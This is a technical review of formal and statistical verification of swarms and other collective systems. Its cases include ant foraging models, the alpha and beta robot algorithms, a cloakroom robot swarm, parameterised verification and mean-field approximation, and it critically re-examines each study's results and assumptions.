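In a well-known laboratory experiment, a colony of Argentine ants gradually settled on the shorter of two bridges between its nest and a food source. Ants leave a scent called pheromone as they walk and prefer the path with more of it. Ants on the shorter bridge complete their trips sooner, so pheromone builds up faster there and attracts more ants.

In the LAbS version, the short path has one intermediate point and the long path has two. An ant at the nest or the food takes the path with more pheromone if the difference exceeds a threshold, and otherwise may take either. The property is that no ant is on the long path after a given number of rounds.

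An exhaustive check found a violation in which every ant takes the long path first, so the short path has no pheromone and the ants keep avoiding it. De Nicola and colleagues call this unrealistic, because real ants spread out over both paths at first. If each ant chose its path by tossing a fair coin, all the ants would take the long path once in 1,024 runs with ten ants, and once in about 34 million runs with 25.

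The simulations, however, failed far more often than that. The table gives the percentage of runs that satisfied the property after 25 rounds.

| Ants | Threshold equal to colony size | Half of colony size | A quarter of colony size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.5 | 48.5 | 59 |
| 15 | 35.5 | 84 | 66.5 |
| 20 | 44.5 | 78 | 75 |
| 25 | 52 | 77 | 70 |

Even in the best case, 16% of runs still had an ant on the long path. Some of these colonies may still have been moving towards the short path, because 25 rounds allow an ant only about a dozen moves, or three round trips by the short path. Others may have settled permanently on the long path. The property does not distinguish these cases because it describes the colony at a single moment. The formula "eventually always, no ant is on the long path" would distinguish them, but a finite simulation cannot determine whether it holds without a way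 to recognise that a colony has stopped changing.

All the percentages in the study are multiples of 0.5. Results from 1,000 runs would normally include figures such as 28.3%, so either De Nicola and colleagues rounded the results or they used fewer runs than they state. With 200 runs, the 84% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

An exhaustive check can also prove that a property holds. In *Rigorous Analysis of Idealised Pathfinding Ants in Higher-Order Logic*, Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2024) proved that, in a variant of this model, a colony of any size converges once the short path has more pheromone and keeps its lead for one step.

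### Ants on a grid

The foraging model in *Intuitive Modelling and Formal Analysis of Collective Behaviour in Foraging Ants* (De Nicola, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2023) is larger. Ten ants explore a grid of 20 by 20 squares with food near the middle and a nest at the edge, ten squares away in a straight line. An ant that finds food walks straight home and marks each square on the way. Exploring ants sample two nearby squares, move to one if it is marked, and otherwise move at random. At least one ant starts at the food, and the others start some distance from the straight path.

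In 200 simulated runs of 800 steps, the average distance from the path fell below two squares after 21 rounds and was 0.6 after 80. With 16 copies of SLiVER running at once on a 40-core machine, one run finished about every 13 minutes, so the 200 runs took about 43 hours. The 9,701 runs that the Clopper-Pearson method needs for a margin of one percentage point would take about 88 days. De Nicola and colleagues acknowledge that this is slow and explain that they built SLiVER for exhaustive analysis. A conventional simulator would be much faster, but it would need a separate translation of the model.

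They then used SLiVER to check whether, in every run, all ten ants are within two squares of the path after 800 steps. SLiVER found a run in which the colony gathers round the path but one ant ends up three squares away, next to the nest. De Nicola and colleagues attribute this to the ants' unreliable sense of smell, and present it as an example of behaviour that simulation can easily miss.

The published rules suggest a more specific cause. With the settings used, an ant samples only the squares diagonally above to the right and diagonally below to the left. Returning ants stop marking one square before the nest, so an ant beside the nest and one row above the path samples two unmarked squares and moves at random. If all its random moves were equally likely, an ant setting out from the nest would have about a 1 in 27 chance of being three rows above the path after three moves. The failure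 is probably not rare, and a designer could remove it by having ants mark the nest square too or sample more squares.

The counterexample also depends on how strict the property is. This run would satisfy a requirement that at least nine of the ten ants be near the path, though the checker might then find another run in which two ants stray.

Exhaustive checking can also find a run with a desired outcome. De Nicola and colleagues started the model with exactly one ant at the food and asked SLiVER to verify the opposite of what they hoped for, that every run ends with at least one ant far from the path. The check failed, and its counterexample was a run in which all ten ants gathered at the path. This proves that one successful ant can be enough to organise the colony, but does not show how often that happens.

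### An order of events, proved

The fourth model is the only one of these for which SLiVER proved the property the researchers hoped to see. Six ants walk along a bar 12 squares long. When two meet, both turn round, and an ant that reaches an end falls off. Their starting order and directions are fixed. To find out which collisions and falls must come before which others, the researchers added an event log that does not change how the ants behave.

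They worked in two stages:

1. They checked the statement "after B steps, every ant has fallen" for larger and larger values of B until SLiVER verified it. From then on nothing more can happen, so a check of that length covers the whole life of the system.
2. They took pairs of events and checked whether one must come before the other in every run. If neither order was certain, the two events were independent.

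After 23 checks, the result was a diagram of the order of all ten events, four collisions and six falls. It closely matched one that other researchers had worked out by hand. The first stage makes the bounded check complete. This works because the system is certain to stop, whereas a swarm or market that keeps running has no such bound.

### Is the proof about the code?

All these results concern models, not the software that robots run. SLiVER translates a LAbS specification into C only so that a checker can analyse it. Engineers usually write the robots' software separately, in languages such as C++ or Python, and may introduce an error that the model does not contain. A model can also assume that agents observe more than real ones could. Each bird in the flock checks whether another bird is isolated by comparing that bird's position with those of all the others. De Nicola and colleagues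 argue that a bird could tell this by looking around, but LAbS users must judge for themselves whether such an observation is realistic, and a drone with a short-range sensor might not be able to make it.

One approach is to generate the running program from the verified specification and prove the translation correct. AbC already had implementations in Java, Go and Erlang, but none came with such a proof. De Nicola, Duong and Loreti therefore built ABEL, an implementation of AbC in Erlang, a language designed for distributed systems, and a translator that turns AbC specifications into ABEL programs.

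AbC assumes that a message reaches all its receivers in a single step, while Erlang sends separate messages that can arrive at different times. This difference is the hard part, because it can break a program such as the search for the largest number. Suppose two components both hold the largest number. In AbC, one announces it first, and the other immediately sets its flag to false and can no longer announce. If messages took time, both could announce before either received the other's message. Each would then set its flag to false, and no component would be marked as holding the maximum.

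ABEL prevents this by passing all messages through an infrastructure that numbers them and requiring every component to process them in numerical order. The second component must process the first one's message before sending its own, so it drops out, as it would in the AbC model.

De Nicola, Duong and Loreti proved that every run of the ABEL program corresponds to a run of the AbC model, so any property that holds in all runs of the model also holds in all runs of the program. They also proved that whenever the model can take a step, so can the program, so the program cannot avoid a forbidden state merely by getting stuck.

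The correspondence holds in only one direction, because numbering the messages rules out some runs that the model allows. De Nicola and colleagues write that any property proved for the specification carries over to the implementation, but this is too broad if it includes claims that something *can* happen. A proof like the one for the foraging ants, that some run leads the whole colony to the path, might not carry over, because the program might never produce that run.

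The proof also covers only a simplified formal description of ABEL that captures the essentials of Erlang, not the Erlang code itself, because a proof about the real code would have to include Erlang's large standard libraries. A bug in those libraries, or a network that loses messages in a way the description does not allow, could still break a verified program. Still, this approach leaves far less unproven than writing a separate program by hand, which would have no proven connection to the model.

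ABEL's developers suggest verifying a specification with a few components, then running the generated program with many more. They argue that correctness typically does not depend on the number of components. This assumption is plausible for finding the largest number, where each component does the same thing however many others there are. It is much less safe for emergent properties, which may appear or disappear as an ensemble grows. In the two-path ant model, with the threshold equal to the size of the colony, the share of successful runs after 25 rounds rose from 28.5% with ten ants to 52% with 25 ants. If the translation is correct, a result proved for the model also holds for the code, but extending that result from ten agents to a thousand takes a separate proof.

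## What have the methods found, and did it hold outside the model?

A correct translation links a verified model to the code that runs, but researchers have tested far less often whether the model also fits the world in which the code runs. The table shows what they compared their results with in the main applied studies.

| System | Size | Method | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island Model of economic growth | 20 agents | Statistical | The original model's results |
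| Flocking birds | 100 birds | Statistical | Nothing outside the simulator |
| City fire service | 10 districts | Statistical | Nothing outside the simulator |
| Edinburgh bicycle sharing | One city's scheme | Spatial logic and simulation | Data from the working scheme |
| Robots that keep together | 2 or 3 robots | Exhaustive | A simulation and a known flaw |
| Foraging robots | 100 to 500 robots | Exhaustive, on head counts | Earlier simulations |
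| Small aircraft | 5 to 20 aircraft | Exhaustive and statistical | 500 earlier simulation trials |
| Cloakroom robots | 5 robots | Exhaustive, on simulation data | Five trials with physical robots |

Only the cloakroom study tested its own property on physical machines, and only the Edinburgh study used measurements from a working system.

### Simulated societies

The Island Model, by the economists Giorgio Fagiolo and Giovanni Dosi, represents technologies as islands scattered over a grid. Twenty agents start on one island at the centre. Agents called miners work on known islands and produce output. At each step a miner may leave to explore at random, or imitate a more productive island by moving there after receiving a signal from it. Islands further from the centre tend to be more productive.

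Blando and colleagues restructured the original program so that MultiVeStA could run it, and tracked the average logarithm of total output for 201 steps. This average levelled off at about 10.4 when agents stopped exploring at step 50, and reached about 22.7 when they kept exploring. On a natural logarithmic scale, that gap means output about 220,000 times larger. As in the original study, growth was fastest when each miner left to explore with a probability of about 0.1 per step. The analysis covered only 11 probabilities between 0 and 1, so the true optimum could lie some way to either side of 0.1.

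They then varied one parameter at a time and used Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. Six of the seven comparisons showed a difference at the final step. The exception involved ρ, the rate at which signals fade with distance. The model multiplies the chance of receiving a signal by e^(−ρd), where d is the distance. Output was lower at ρ = 3 than at ρ = 1, but the test detected no further change at ρ = 5. This may be because agents learn almost nothing from other islands at either of the higher values. At a distance of one square, the factor is 37% for ρ = 1, 5% for ρ = 3 and under 1% for ρ = 5.

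The test did not prove that the two settings are equal. Blando and colleagues accepted confidence intervals up to one logarithmic unit wide, so the test could easily miss a gap of half a unit, or 65% more output. Settings in which agents carried more than a tenth of their past skills over to new islands never reached the target precision, and the model's default is a half.

Matching Fagiolo and Dosi's results shows that the restructured program behaves like the old one. It is not evidence about real economies.

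There is even less to compare the flocking study with. *Statistical Model Checking of Python Agent-Based Models* (Vandin, 2025) connects MultiVeStA to the Mesa library and analyses 100 simulated birds that steer towards their neighbours, match their direction and avoid collisions. The program represents a predator from step 200 to step 400 by reversing the rule that draws birds together, whereas the predator in the LAbS flock is an agent.

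MultiVeStA estimated two quantities at 120 time points, with at most 600 runs for each estimate. At first a bird could see about four others on average. The number rose to about 17 before the attack, fell back to roughly its starting level, and reached about 25 by the end. When the attraction between birds was three times as strong, the number reached 45 before the attack, but runs then differed so much that some confidence intervals were 2.6 wide instead of the intended 1.

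The second quantity was a bird's distance from the centre of its visible neighbours. The curves for weak and strong attraction looked alike, but t-tests showed a difference at about half of the time points, mainly between steps 75 and 200. If there were no real effect, 120 tests at the 5% level would produce only about six differences.

Vandin also applied the tool to Schelling's model on a board of 400 squares and estimated the long-run share of contented agents. Many short runs gave 0.98, and one long run gave 1.02, which is impossible for a share. Vandin had added random noise with an average of zero because the long-run algorithms are less robust when a quantity stops changing, and this noise pushed the second estimate above 1. Both estimates are within the requested precision.

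### Cities and infrastructure

Riders in a bicycle-sharing scheme have trouble when a station has no bikes to take or no free docks for returning one. *Qualitative and Quantitative Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties with SSTL* (2017) studies a simulated scheme using signal spatio-temporal logic, which combines time bounds with distances. The model has 733 stations, each with 20 to 40 docks, and 57,713 users.

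When a cluster of bike-sharing stations is full, riders have nowhere nearby to park. In *Exploring Spatio-temporal Properties of Bike-sharing Systems*, Ciancia, Latella and colleagues linked such clusters to surprisingly long trips, but at first they could show clusters only in individual simulation runs. In *A tool-chain for statistical spatio-temporal model checking of bike sharing systems* (2016), they joined their simulator to a spatial checker, which decides whether a cluster exists in each run, and to MultiVeStA, which uses the results to estimate how likely clusters are to form.

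*Probing the Performance of the Edinburgh Bike Sharing System using SSTL* uses the logic to identify problems that could arise in a real scheme as demand grows. The researchers then built a model in CARMA to explore future scenarios, including ways of redistributing bicycles without central control. They used operational data to set the model's parameters and to validate it, which supports the model at the levels of demand the scheme has experienced. Its forecasts for higher demand depend on riders continuing to behave in the same way.

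Larger infrastructure projects have published less. DANSE, a European project, developed methods for systems of systems, which are groups of independently managed systems that work together. Legay, Quilbeuf and Oquendo report that the project used statistical model checking on a national water system, to check that customers would get enough water, and on an air traffic management system, to check that it would be operational more than 99% of the time over 25 years. That target allows up to three months of outage in total. Arnold and colleagues could not describe the industrial models for confidentiality reasons, so outsiders cannot judge how well the models matched the real systems.

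Their published example is an invented city with ten districts, a fire headquarters, fire stations, vehicles and crews. While plotting simulations, they noticed an unwanted emergent behaviour in which fires grew until they covered entire districts. They wrote a formula for its absence only after seeing it. From 265 runs, they estimated that the formula holds with probability 0.962, with a margin of 0.1 at 99% confidence, and concluded that the chance of such a fire was between 0 and 0.14. The estimate implies that such fires occurred in ten of the runs, so the chance could not be zero. The Clopper-Pearson interval for ten failures in 265 runs is about 0.014 to 0.08.

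### Swarms compared with earlier work

The alpha algorithm makes a robot turn back when it has too few neighbours in radio range. Dixon, Winfield and colleagues checked it exhaustively in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, for two and three robots on small square grids whose edges wrap round. They required every robot to keep regaining contact with at least one other indefinitely. On a 5 by 5 grid, a robot has 25 positions, four directions and two modes, or 200 states. Two robots therefore have 40,000 joint states and three have 8 million.

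Whether the property held depended on how the model handled time. When robots moved one at a time, it failed even for two robots, under each of three rules for whose turn came next. When all robots moved at once, it held for two robots and failed for three. Dixon and colleagues argued that simultaneous movement is closer to what real robots do, because they move at nearly the same speed and check their contacts several times per step. They had expected the loosest turn rule to be the most realistic, since real robots have no common clock, but that rule lets one robot take hundreds of steps while another stands still. Their argument is reasonable, though they arrived at it after seeing the failures. The checker could not distinguish failures caused by the algorithm from those caused by the model of time.

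In the three-robot failure, two robots travel north in radio contact, one directly ahead of the other, while the third heads south and loses contact after one step. It turns round and follows at the same speed, two squares behind the rear robot, just out of range. The leading pair never turn back, because each still has a neighbour. Some runs still failed when the radio range was doubled or when robots needed two neighbours instead of one.

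Dixon and colleagues then started a separate NetLogo simulation from the conditions in the counterexamples and saw the same kinds of failure. The failures also matched a weakness that Nembrini, who devised the algorithm, had described in 2005 after work with simulated and real robots, in which a group joined to the rest of the swarm by a single link can drift away. He designed his beta algorithm to overcome this weakness. The check found a real but already known design flaw using a model of only three robots. The algorithm passed with two robots, so stopping there could have misled the researchers.

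Larger swarms require a coarser model. Konur, Dixon and Fisher, in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, studied robots that search for food, grab it, carry it home and rest. They recorded how many robots were in each activity, rather than tracking each robot, and used equations to update the numbers. This let them check swarms of 100 to 500 robots. The swarm gained energy when each searching robot's chance of finding food per step was above about 0.5, and lost energy below that.

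Using PRISM, Konur and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.59 that the swarm's energy would stay at or above its starting level from step 2,000 onwards. The calculation covered many swarm sizes and every chance of finding food from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The equations, rounded to whole robots, appear to leave little else to chance, so 0.59 is probably the share of these settings in which the swarm keeps its energy at that level. An operator would need the result for their own swarm's size and chance of finding food. Konur and colleagues reproduced earlier simulation results, but they left out the manoeuvres robots use to avoid one another, which matter more as a swarm becomes crowded.

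In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt could compare their results with detailed published ones. In their scenario, small aircraft leave a base to find a user in a disaster area and form a chain of radio relays. Some aircraft hold their position and store a virtual pheromone, which influences the route that later aircraft take. An earlier team had simulated this scenario 500 times for each swarm size, in time steps of 50 milliseconds.

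Gainer and colleagues used ten-second steps, launched one aircraft per step, allowed only a few levels of pheromone, and ignored collisions, which had affected 2.6% of the aircraft in the earlier simulations. The average probability of finding the user within 30 minutes was still close to the published figures for swarms of 5 to 20. The gaps were larger for 5, 9, 10 and 16 aircraft, and they attribute these gaps to the small samples. That is plausible for small gaps, since 500 trials give a margin of error of up to about four percentage points.

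The comparison averaged over all possible user positions, which hides wide differences between them. With five aircraft, the probability ranged from 98% at a position 200 metres from the base to 4% at one 500 metres away. Two models could have similar averages but give different probabilities for the distant positions, which matter most to a rescue team. Exhaustive checking worked only for five, six and seven aircraft, and the other results came from random sampling. The study included no real flights.

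### One swarm at four levels of realism

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, studied one swarm at four levels, using a formal model, a simple simulator, a detailed physics simulator and physical robots. They call this a corroborative approach, because evidence from several levels should inspire more confidence than evidence from one.

The swarm runs a cloakroom at public events. Robots wander at random until they find a carrier, a small platform for coats and other belongings. They drive underneath, lift it and wander on until they reach a deposit area along one wall. In the tests, five robots handled three carriers in an arena 3.7 metres square. A red zone in the far corner protected a fire exit, with an amber margin half a metre wide around it. Abeywickrama and colleagues set these requirements:

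- No robot ever enters the red zone.
- No more than one robot is in the amber zone at any time.
- Fewer than 10% of the robots are stationary outside the deposit area, where stationary means still for more than ten seconds.

In a swarm of five, one robot is already 20%, so the last requirement forbids even a single stationary robot.

The simple simulator produced 1,000 trials of 200 seconds each. It assumed that robots always recognised objects correctly, and it removed each carrier on delivery. The physics simulator produced ten trials. It included friction, collisions and realistic noise, and ran the same control code as the physical robots. Abeywickrama and colleagues then ran five trials with the physical robots and tracked them with overhead cameras, so that errors in the robots' sensors could not affect the measurements.

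Robots entered the red zone at every level. The times they spent near the exit differed considerably:

| Average time in a 200-second trial | Physics simulator | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a swarm moving at random would very likely break an absolute ban on entering the red zone. The zone covers about 11.5% of the floor. If five robots were each positioned independently and uniformly at random in the arena, at least one would be in the zone 46% of the time, or about 91 seconds per trial. A requirement the swarm could plausibly have met would have been a stricter test of the agreement between levels.

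The disagreement matters more to a safety engineer because the physical robots spent longer in every zone than the simulated ones, so the simulator underestimated the hazard. If a regulator had allowed robots to occupy the red zone for up to 50 seconds per trial, the swarm would have passed in simulation and failed in the arena. Both used the same control code, so the difference probably comes from the physical robots and their surroundings, or from chance, but five trials are too few to tell which. The cameras also lost sight of robots, for instance under carriers, so positions were available only 79% to 90% of the time, with one gap of 22.8 seconds.

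The formal model adds less independent evidence than its place among the four levels suggests, because Abeywickrama and colleagues built it from the simulators' output. They averaged the data over all trials, reduced them to 200 time steps, sorted the proportions of robots in each activity into five bands, and entered the result into PRISM as a Markov chain. The version built from the physics simulator had 46 states with a robot in the red zone, matching the average of 46 seconds in the table. The model seems largely to repeat the data, so it was bound to agree with the simulators. Averaging also removes the differences between trials. Counting how many of the 1,000 simple trials included a breach would have estimated the probability of a breach directly, to within about three percentage points.

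PRISM was still useful for exploring the data, and Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote about 55 properties for it. They found that robots in the simple simulator spent more time avoiding one another than searching, picking up or delivering, which could leave the swarm moving without making progress. They proposed random time limits on avoidance and a radio beacon to keep robots away from the fire exit, but had not yet tested either change. The physical trials covered only the fire-exit requirement.

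### Finding the error behind a surprising result

In the cloakroom study, the verification engineers also pointed out that an early version of the simple simulator had no separate step for dropping off a carrier, so a robot that had picked one up went straight back to searching. The designers added the missing step. Process mining can help expose such omissions when a statistical result looks wrong.

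Vandin explains that the combination with MultiVeStA produces a diagram of the behaviour that led to a given result. As with the vending machine, the diagram comes from runs that MultiVeStA has already simulated. The modeller compares it with the intended behaviour. An unexpected arrow or a missing step points to the faulty rule, which the modeller corrects before repeating the same query.

If the estimated number of deliveries in the cloakroom were far below expectations, that number alone would not show whether robots were failing to find carriers, losing them or delivering them without being counted. A diagram with an arrow from "pick up" to "search" and no "drop off" would suggest that deliveries were going uncounted.

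A diagram can show only behaviour that occurred in the sampled runs. A step that never appears in 1,000 runs might still occur in up to about 0.3% of all runs. Ensembles are also harder to draw than single machines, because separate diagrams for each agent leave out the interactions and a joint diagram can become unreadable. Blando and colleagues hope to borrow techniques for discovering how several processes collaborate, and plan to apply process mining to the agents of the Island Model.

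Process mining compares a model with its author's intentions, so it can expose a programming mistake but not a false belief about the world. The corrected cloakroom simulator could produce the diagram its designers expected even if they had wrongly assumed that robots never misidentify an object.

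## Can a property be proved for an ensemble of any size?

The alpha algorithm kept two simulated robots in contact but failed to keep three in contact, so checking one size gives little evidence about the next. Engineers often don't know the size in advance, because robots break down and operators add more. Two approaches do not depend on a fixed size: parameterised verification, which gives proofs, and the mean-field approximation, which gives equations for a large population.

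### One question about infinitely many systems

Parameterised verification starts from a template, the program that each agent runs. If S(n) is the ensemble of n agents running the template, the task is to decide whether S(n) satisfies a formula for every n. For any one n this is ordinary model checking, but there are infinitely many n to check.

Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can solve this problem in general. Roughly, n agents that communicate freely enough can act together as a computer with n units of memory. Checking a property for every n can then amount to deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which Alan Turing had shown no algorithm can do for all programs. Researchers therefore restrict how the agents interact or what the formulas can express, or they accept a tool that sometimes gives no answer.

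### Emergence as a threshold

*Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) defines a property as emergent if there is a number t, the emergence threshold, such that S(n) satisfies the property for every n ≥ t. The definition allows smaller ensembles to fail because a behaviour such as flocking may need a minimum number of birds.

This definition is exact, but it doesn't quite match the everyday idea of emergence. Under it, a formation that holds for 10 to 1,000 robots but breaks down from crowding in larger groups is not emergent, though it would satisfy an engineer with 500 robots. A property that holds at every size, such as staying inside the arena, is emergent even if nobody finds it surprising.

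The model's assumptions are strong. Every robot runs the same program with finitely many states, and all robots move at once on a finite square grid whose edges wrap around. Each robot reacts only to the set of actions that robots within range perform, so it can detect, for example, that some nearby robot turned left, but not how many did.

The proof depends on that last restriction. If a robot is added to any run of a swarm, and it starts where an existing robot starts and copies its every move, the sets of actions stay the same, so the other robots behave as before. A larger swarm can therefore do everything a smaller one can, and possibly more. The truth of a formula can depend on only a limited amount of this extra behaviour, so beyond some size the formula is either true for every swarm or false for every swarm.

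The procedure finds such a size and then checks which case applies:

1. Build one finite model that keeps the exact state of the few agents the formula mentions and, for all the others, records only which states at least one agent occupies.
2. List the behaviours of this model, and cut off each one when a cycle has repeated more often than the formula can detect. The limit depends on how deeply the formula nests its time operators.
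3. Work out how many agents it takes to produce each remaining behaviour, and take the largest number as t.
4. Check S(t) with an ordinary model checker. If the property holds there, it holds for every larger swarm. If it fails, it fails for every larger swarm.

The procedure always ends with an answer, although t may not be the smallest possible threshold.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this procedure to a simplified version of Nembrini's beta algorithm on a 5 by 5 grid. When a robot loses sight of a neighbour, it turns back if too few of its remaining neighbours can still detect the lost robot. The property was that every robot knows that it will eventually be permanently connected to every other robot, directly or through a chain of neighbours. The calculation gave t = 16, and a swarm of 16 does not satisfy the property, so no larger swarm does. The property is strict, since even a swarm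 that kept splitting briefly and reuniting would violate it. The researchers had not yet built the procedure into a tool.

### Forgetting which agent is which

The finite model in step 1 is a form of counter abstraction. Because the agents are identical, a checker can track how many are in each state and ignore which ones. A hundred robots with four states each have about 1.6 × 10^60 joint states, but only 176,851 possible combinations of counts. The number of combinations still grows with the swarm, so a parameterised checker records only whether each state is empty or occupied. That leaves 15 possibilities for a swarm of any size.

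*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) used this coarsest version to check formulas about all possible runs. The abstract model does not record whether a robot leaving a mode was the last one there, so it allows the mode either to become empty or to stay occupied. Every run of every real swarm then has a counterpart in the abstract model, so a formula that holds for all the abstract runs also holds for all the real ones.

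A violation in the abstract model does not by itself prove that a real swarm can violate the property. For example, if robots can switch from searching to resting but never back, the abstract model includes a run in which robots stop searching one after another forever, even though every real swarm would run out of searchers.

When the abstract check fails, the tool looks for a cutoff, a number c such that the formula has the same truth value in S(c) and in every larger swarm. It compares the real swarm of c robots with the abstract model for c − 1. If the real swarm can match the abstract model's steps, and extra robots could never block it, c is a cutoff and the tool only needs to check sizes up to c. Some systems have no cutoff, so the search may never end.

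For the alpha algorithm on a 5 by 5 grid, the tool took about nine minutes to find a cutoff of 3 and 15 seconds to check a swarm of that size. The property that every robot knows it will keep regaining contact fails for one robot, holds for two and fails for three. Because the cutoff is 3, the property also fails for every larger swarm, so adding more robots does not restore it. Checking sizes one by one ran out of time at seven robots.

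The failing run has the same pattern as the one Dixon and colleagues found, in which a single robot trails the others just out of range. In a larger swarm, all the extra robots can set off with the leading group because they all start on one square and never collide. Kouvaros and Lomuscio note that their method cannot handle collision avoidance, so even for a thousand robots on 25 squares, the theorem assumes that robots can pass through one another.

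The result also doesn't show how likely failure is. If each of n robots picked one of the four starting directions at random, the chance that exactly one would set off directly away from all the others is n/4^(n−1), which is 19% for three robots and less than one in ten billion for 20. Other failures may be more common, but a yes-or-no method does not distinguish frequent failures from extremely rare ones.

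### Probabilities at every size

Lomuscio and Pirovano's *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* extends the threshold definition to requirements such as "with probability at least 0.95, within 13 steps". The method uses the fact that if an agent has any chance of taking an action, at least one agent in a large enough ensemble will almost certainly take it. The abstract model assumes that at least one always does. If the property's probability in that model exceeds the required level, the property is emergent, and it remains to find how many agents make the assumption nearly true.

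Their test case is a swarm of ants that must visit every square of a grid that wraps around. Each ant raises the number on its square, reads the numbers on the four neighbouring squares, and moves to the one with the lowest number, breaking ties at random. The table gives the number of ants that is enough to cover the whole grid in time with a given probability.

| Required probability | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% | 99% |
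|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 grid, 7 steps | 16 | 20 | 26 | 38 | 51 |
| 5 by 5 grid, 13 steps | 70 | 85 | 105 | 145 | 183 |

A move takes three steps, and the farthest square is two moves away on the small grid and four on the larger one. With one more step for the final mark, the totals are 7 and 13 steps, so a large enough swarm covers the grid as fast as the distances allow.

The thresholds in the top row come from a coupon collector's problem. An ant on the small grid has eight equally likely two-move routes, and 16 is the smallest number of ants for which all eight routes are in use with probability at least 25%. This threshold is cautious, because two routes lead to each of the four far squares and the swarm needs only one route to each. On a 10 by 10 grid, the tool took 3.9 seconds to establish that covering the grid in 31 steps is emergent, meaning that a large enough swarm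 will do it. But it ran out of time looking for the threshold number of ants, which requires listing every route.

*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2019) removes the need for a time limit. An imaginary scheduler chooses which agent acts next, and the tool computes the highest probability that any scheduler can achieve in the abstract model. No real swarm can exceed this probability, but if it is too high to be useful, the method gives no conclusion.

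In their foraging example, a resting robot sets out with probability 0.5 when it acts, and a searching robot finds food with probability 0.3. The tool showed that, for any number of robots, the chance of two deliveries in fewer than six steps is at most 50%. This bound is very loose, because the true probability is zero. Only one robot acts per step, however large the swarm is, and each delivery takes at least three actions to set out, find food and deposit it. The tool's bound is higher than zero because, once one robot is carrying food, the abstract model records only that the carrying state is occupied, so it can allow a second deposit straight after the first.

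Lomuscio and Pirovano's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* presents a later version that allows several kinds of agent, each in any number. In one example, robots move along a track and should stop between positions 19 and 21. Some have sensors whose readings can be off by up to two positions in either direction, with all five possible readings equally likely. A robot that reads 20 or more stops and signals the robots without sensors to stop too. At position 18, each sensor already has a one in five chance of reading 20. With n sensor robots, the chance of at least one false alarm there is 1 − 0.8^n, which is 20% for one robot and 79% for seven.

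In the tool's analysis, the worst-case chance that a robot without a sensor stops in the wrong place rose with the number of sensor robots. The abstract model, which covers every number of sensor robots, gave an upper bound of 1 on that chance, so no useful guarantee holds at every size.

Another example gave a stronger result. Transmitters send messages over four channels while other agents jam them, and an attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 on a clear channel and 0.3 on a jammed one. With any number of transmitters and jammers, the chance that fewer than six messages get through in 45 rounds is at most 0.26%. Assuming one attempt per round, always on a jammed channel, gives the same figure.

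### Populations that decide by meeting

Population protocols are a simpler model in which parameterised proofs go further. Agents have a few states and no location. They meet at random, usually in pairs, and change state according to fixed rules. Blondin, Esparza and colleagues (2020), in *Checking Qualitative Liveness Properties of Replicated Systems with Stochastic Scheduling*, give an example in which the agents decide whether more of them started with Yes than with No. Every agent starts active, and there are four rules:

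- When an active Yes meets an active No, both become passive, one saying Yes and the other No.
- When an active Yes meets a passive No, the passive agent switches to Yes.
- When an active No meets a passive Yes, the passive agent switches to No.
- When a passive Yes meets a passive No, both say No.

Only the first rule changes the number of active agents, and it removes one from each side, so the difference between the numbers of active Yes and active No agents never changes. If Yes starts ahead, all the active No agents eventually disappear and at least one active Yes remains. From then on there is always some chance that the active Yes agents convert every passive No before any conversion is undone. Because the population is finite, this eventually happens with probability 1. After that every agent says Yes and none of the rules can change anything.

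The argument does not depend on the number of agents. Blondin and colleagues proved that whenever a property of this kind holds, a proof in similar stages exists, and that an algorithm can in principle find it. In the worst case, the algorithm needs too much computation to be practical, so their tool searches only for simple stages. It verified the majority protocol for every population size in under a second.

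Complicated agents are the main obstacle. One family of protocols decides whether at least c agents started in a particular state, and each agent needs c + 1 states. The tool took about 20 minutes for c = 80 and more than an hour for c = 90.

### Replacing the crowd with an equation

The mean-field, or fluid, approximation describes large populations directly but does not give exact proofs. Hillston presents it as a way to analyse collective adaptive systems whose models have too many states to solve numerically.

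Suppose a behaviour spreads by contact, as when a robot starts signalling after it meets one that is signalling. Each active agent meets others at random at rate β, and any inactive agent it meets becomes active. Each active agent drops the behaviour at rate γ. Let x be the active share of N agents. The Nx active agents make Nβx meetings per unit of time, and a share 1 − x of those are with inactive agents. The population therefore gains Nβx(1 − x) active agents per unit of time and loses Nγx. Dividing by N gives

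dx/dt = βx(1 − x) − γx.

The equation no longer depends on the number of agents. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the right-hand side becomes x(1 − 2x), which is positive when x is between zero and one half and negative when it is above one half. The active share therefore approaches a steady state of one half from any starting value above zero. Starting from 1%, it is 38% at time 5 and 49.9% at time 10.

Thomas Kurtz proved in 1970 that equations of this kind are the correct limit for a broad class of random populations. For any fixed length of time and margin of error, the probability that the real share differs from the equation's solution by more than the margin during that time goes to zero as N grows. In this example, the share typically differs from one half by about 7 percentage points with 100 agents and 0.7 points with 10,000.

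Fluid model checking, which Luca Bortolussi and Jane Hillston introduced in 2012, uses the equation to check properties of a single agent in the ensemble. It models the agent as a small Markov chain whose rates depend on x(t), so the checker never has to represent the other agents. For example, the property might be that an inactive agent becomes active within one time unit with probability at least 0.6. The agent becomes active at rate 2x(t). In the steady state that rate is 1, so the probability is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%, and the property holds. At the start, with 1% active, the probability is only about 3%. The property becomes true at about time 5.8, so a checker has to track when it holds.

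### Where the equation fails

In any finite population, the active agents can all happen to drop the behaviour before they pass it on. The chance may be tiny, but it is always there, so this eventually happens with probability 1. The behaviour then never returns, because nobody is left to copy. But the equation's solution approaches one half and stays near it. The formula "from some moment on, at least 40% of agents are always active" is therefore true of the equation but false for every finite population.

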